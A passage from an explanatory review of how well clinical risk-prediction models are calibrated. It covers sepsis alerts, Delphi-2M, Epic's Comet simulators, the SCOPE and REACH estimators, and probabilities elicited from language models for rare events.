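Oregon had three times MetroHealth's rate of false alarms, yet a larger share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there. If each hospital's error rates stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be correct with Oregon's sepsis rate, and only about 8% of Oregon's would be correct with MetroHealth's. Comparing hospitals by the share of correct alerts can therefore rank the weaker model higher.

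Wong and colleagues attribute the differences in AUROC mainly to the patients. Michigan and Oregon are referral centres with longer stays and more sepsis that begins in hospital, which is harder to predict. A hospital's routines also affect the results. The developer advises ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and following this advice excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases from the study. Counting those cases as missed lowers sensitivity from 60% to 54% at Emory and to 42% at Michigan.

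The second version beat the first at every site, where the first version's AUROC in the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. However, the sites had tuned only the second version, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from using local data and how much from a better model. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospitalisations (3.3%). The AUROC was 0.86, which suggests that the improvement doesn't depend entirely on tuning.

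That figure uses one score per hospitalisation: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested hourly predictions of whether sepsis would begin within the next eight hours, AUROC fell to 0.62, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to about 4%. The lower event fraction explains some of the drop in correct alerts, because sepsis doesn't begin in most eight-hour periods even for patients who eventually develop it, but it can't explain the drop in AUROC. Tuttle and colleagues argue that choosing scores with hindsight inflates AUROC, partly because patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours and so had little time to reach a high score.

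It isn't clear how far this result applies elsewhere. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study in which a locally tuned version with the same eight-hour horizon had an AUROC of 0.84 per prediction. Their method also compares patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, which may be a harder test than pooling all scores.

None of this shows whether the model is overconfident, meaning that the risks it gives are too extreme. Tuttle and colleagues describe its 0-to-100 score as a measure of higher or lower risk, not an absolute probability. A hospital therefore has to choose its threshold from local outcomes. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

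### Delphi-2M and the habits of record keepers

Pretraining on very large collections of records may not solve these problems, even though the model trains on many more events and, in some cases, data from many hospitals. The model is usually a transformer, a network that learns to predict the next entry in a patient's history much as a language model predicts the next word.

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi-2M, a model with 2.2 million parameters, on data from 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank study. The model predicts rates of death and of more than 1,000 diseases. Within five-year age brackets, its predicted rates closely matched observed case counts, although the main text gives no separate figures for rare diseases. When the researchers applied the model to 1.93 million Danes without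 retraining it, its average AUROC across diseases was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in later UK Biobank data. That drop is small for a change of country, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the predicted rates were accurate in Denmark.

Delphi-2M's predictions also reflect how the UK Biobank collects its data. Some volunteers have linked hospital records, while others have only general-practice records or their own reports. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rates were on average ten times as high in people who already had another hospital entry as in people who didn't. Hospital patients are sicker, so some of this difference is real, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of it comes from gaps in the data. In a health system that holds everyone's hospital records, having no hospital entry would mean something different, and updating the model's intercept wouldn't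 correct for that.

The data also contain no deaths before recruitment, because people had to be alive to volunteer, and most did so between the ages of 40 and 70. A model can therefore match the death rate in this group and still underestimate it in the whole population. The size of the error would vary with age, so adding the same number to everyone's log-odds couldn't correct it.

### Epic's simulated patients

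In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained three much larger models, called Comet, on Cosmos, Epic's pooled database. The models have 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, and the training and test data covered 118 million patients. To estimate a risk, Comet simulates many possible futures for a patient and counts how many contain the event.

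Larger models were better calibrated when predicting the number of visits in the next year. The average calibration error for having no hospital admission fell from 2.7 percentage points in the smallest model to 1.7 in the largest, and for three or more admissions from 0.5 to 0.4. These figures have no uncertainty intervals, and an error of 0.4 points could be large or small depending on how rare three or more admissions are. The test also excluded patients who did not have another visit more than a year later, including everyone who died during the year.

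For rare diseases, Waxler and colleagues measured only how well the models ranked patients by risk. They predicted the first diagnosis of six conditions within two years, with event fractions from 0.3% to 1.3% and about 500 patients with the event in each test. AUROC rose from the smallest model to the largest for five conditions and stayed at 0.80 for heart attack. The largest model had a higher precision-recall area than the best purpose-built model for all six conditions but a higher AUROC for only one. With 500 events, they could also have checked the predicted risks by estimating the calibration intercept to within about 0.1.

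There is reason to expect problems with those risks because Waxler and colleagues simulated 60 futures per patient, so the smallest risk above zero is normally 1 in 60, or 1.7%. The next table shows what would happen if a simulator had learned the true risks in the running example perfectly and produced 60 futures for each of the 100,000 patients.

| Futures containing the event | Average predicted risk | Patients | Events | Event frequency |
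|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73,300 | 262 | 0.36% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 15,900 | 141 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 4,250 | 87 | 2.1% |
| 3 or more | 9.1% | 6,550 | 509 | 7.8% |

The predictions are too extreme at both ends, even though the simulator has no error. About a quarter of the events happen to patients with a predicted risk of zero, and AUROC falls from 0.83 to about 0.79. Waxler and colleagues likewise suspect that simulating too few futures lowered their AUROC for rare diseases, and they found that these tasks were particularly sensitive to the number of futures.

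Comet's formula may bias predicted risks upward. Some simulated futures reach the length limit before the two years are over, and the formula discards these only if they don't contain the event. If one future out of 60 contains the event and 20 others stop early without it, the predicted risk is 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 60. The bias is probably largest for patients with long, busy records. Waxler and colleagues reran unfinished futures up to twice, which should reduce the bias.

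### Better risks from the same simulations

Simulating more futures reduces the noise but takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026) consider an event that affects one patient in 10,000. They calculate that even with 100 simulated futures per patient, more than 90% of patients with ten times the average risk would get a predicted risk of zero.

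Their solution uses information that counting throws away. At every step of a simulation, the model calculates a probability that the next entry will be the event, even if it then draws something else. The first of their two methods, SCOPE, adds up these probabilities until the event occurs or the period ends. The sum is right on average, but it can exceed 1. The second, REACH, prevents the event from occurring in the simulation and records the probability p_t that it would have occurred at each step t. The risk for one simulated future is then

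1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T)

where T is the last step. For example, if the event has a probability of 0.1% at each of 20 steps, the formula gives about 2%, while a count would nearly always give 0.

Solo and colleagues prove that REACH is right on average and never noisier than counting. They tested both methods on 11 outcomes in data from Boston and Chicago hospitals. The methods were as accurate as counting outcomes in 100 simulated futures, with no loss of calibration, and typically used about a third of the computation. For the rarest outcomes, they used less than an eightieth. But the methods only recover the risk that the model has learned, so if that risk is wrong for a new hospital, their estimates will be wrong too, even if they are less noisy.

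### Does a larger model give better risks for rare events?

Epic's newest model has 4.3 billion parameters and covers children. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) report in *Curiosity-0826-4B* that it generally matches or beats its 1-billion-parameter predecessor. The AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.79 for new asthma in children, and between 0.82 and 0.94 for death in several groups of adults. Nagarathnam and colleagues say that local calibration and performance at different event frequencies, among other things, still need validation, and they warn that the records can miss deaths at home.

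Smaller studies give mixed results. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) used simulated futures to predict eight hospital events over seven days, including death in hospital, and its calibration curves were close to the ideal line. All but one of the events were infrequent. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a transformer ranked patients better than boosted trees and logistic regression did, but after recalibration all three were equally well calibrated. For the rarest complications, the transformer didn't predict a high risk for any patient, so the study couldn't test whether its high predictions would be right. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* reaches the conclusion in its title for models pretrained on ordinary tables of data. Its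 tests include patients from hospitals and countries that were not in the development data.

Larger models seem to rank patients better, and the Comet results show better calibration for visit counts. No published comparison appears to show whether scale reduces overconfidence about rare diseases. Waxler and colleagues also split their data at random by patient, so the training and test patients came from the same health systems. Epic could answer both questions with its existing data by leaving whole health systems out of training, then reporting calibration curves for rare diseases in those systems, with event counts and intervals. The Comet test set alone contains 11.8 million patients, so a disease with an event fraction of 0.3% would provide tens of thousands of events.

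### Asking a language model for a risk

A general language model can estimate a patient's risk without training on local outcomes. The user describes the patient in words, then either asks for the risk as a number (the verbalized probability) or asks whether the event will happen and reads the probability the model assigns to "yes" (the implicit probability). *TRIAGE* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of six open models on five medical datasets, in which verbalized probabilities discriminated less well than implicit ones, especially for small models and imbalanced data.

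One reason may be that health records contain outcomes but not true risks, so there is no correct number to train a model to state. According to *TRIAGE*, using the outcome itself as the target would teach the model to state only extreme values. The probability of the word "yes" doesn't have this problem, because training on outcomes with cross-entropy pushes it towards the event frequency, as in any other risk model. Without that training, there is no particular reason to expect the probability to match a hospital's event fraction.

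*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that the risks it elicited from GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model were poorly calibrated. Earlier work had reported predictions that were too extreme, but these calibration curves often lay entirely above or below the ideal line, meaning that a model's risks for a given task were consistently too high or too low. This kind of error is easier to correct, because an intercept update on a modest number of local events could remove much of it. Predictions closer to 0 or 1 were more often right, especially on tasks where the model performed well. This is weak evidence when the event is rare, because a model can be right about nearly everyone by predicting a risk close to zero for everyone.

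*MedJev* (2026) warns that a language model may rank patients correctly but misjudge how common the outcome is in a new population. Few researchers check for this error. *CURA* (2026), which proposes further training to improve calibration, reports that the vast majority of studies of clinical language models concentrate on discrimination, or how well a model ranks patients.

Most of the named models are also old; GPT-4o-mini, for example, dates from 2024. *TRIAGE* includes a comparison using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, on intensive-care patients, but it measures the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects only how well the model ranks patients by risk. There seems to be no published test that reports event counts and uncertainty intervals and checks whether the leading language models of late 2026 give calibrated risks for rare clinical events.
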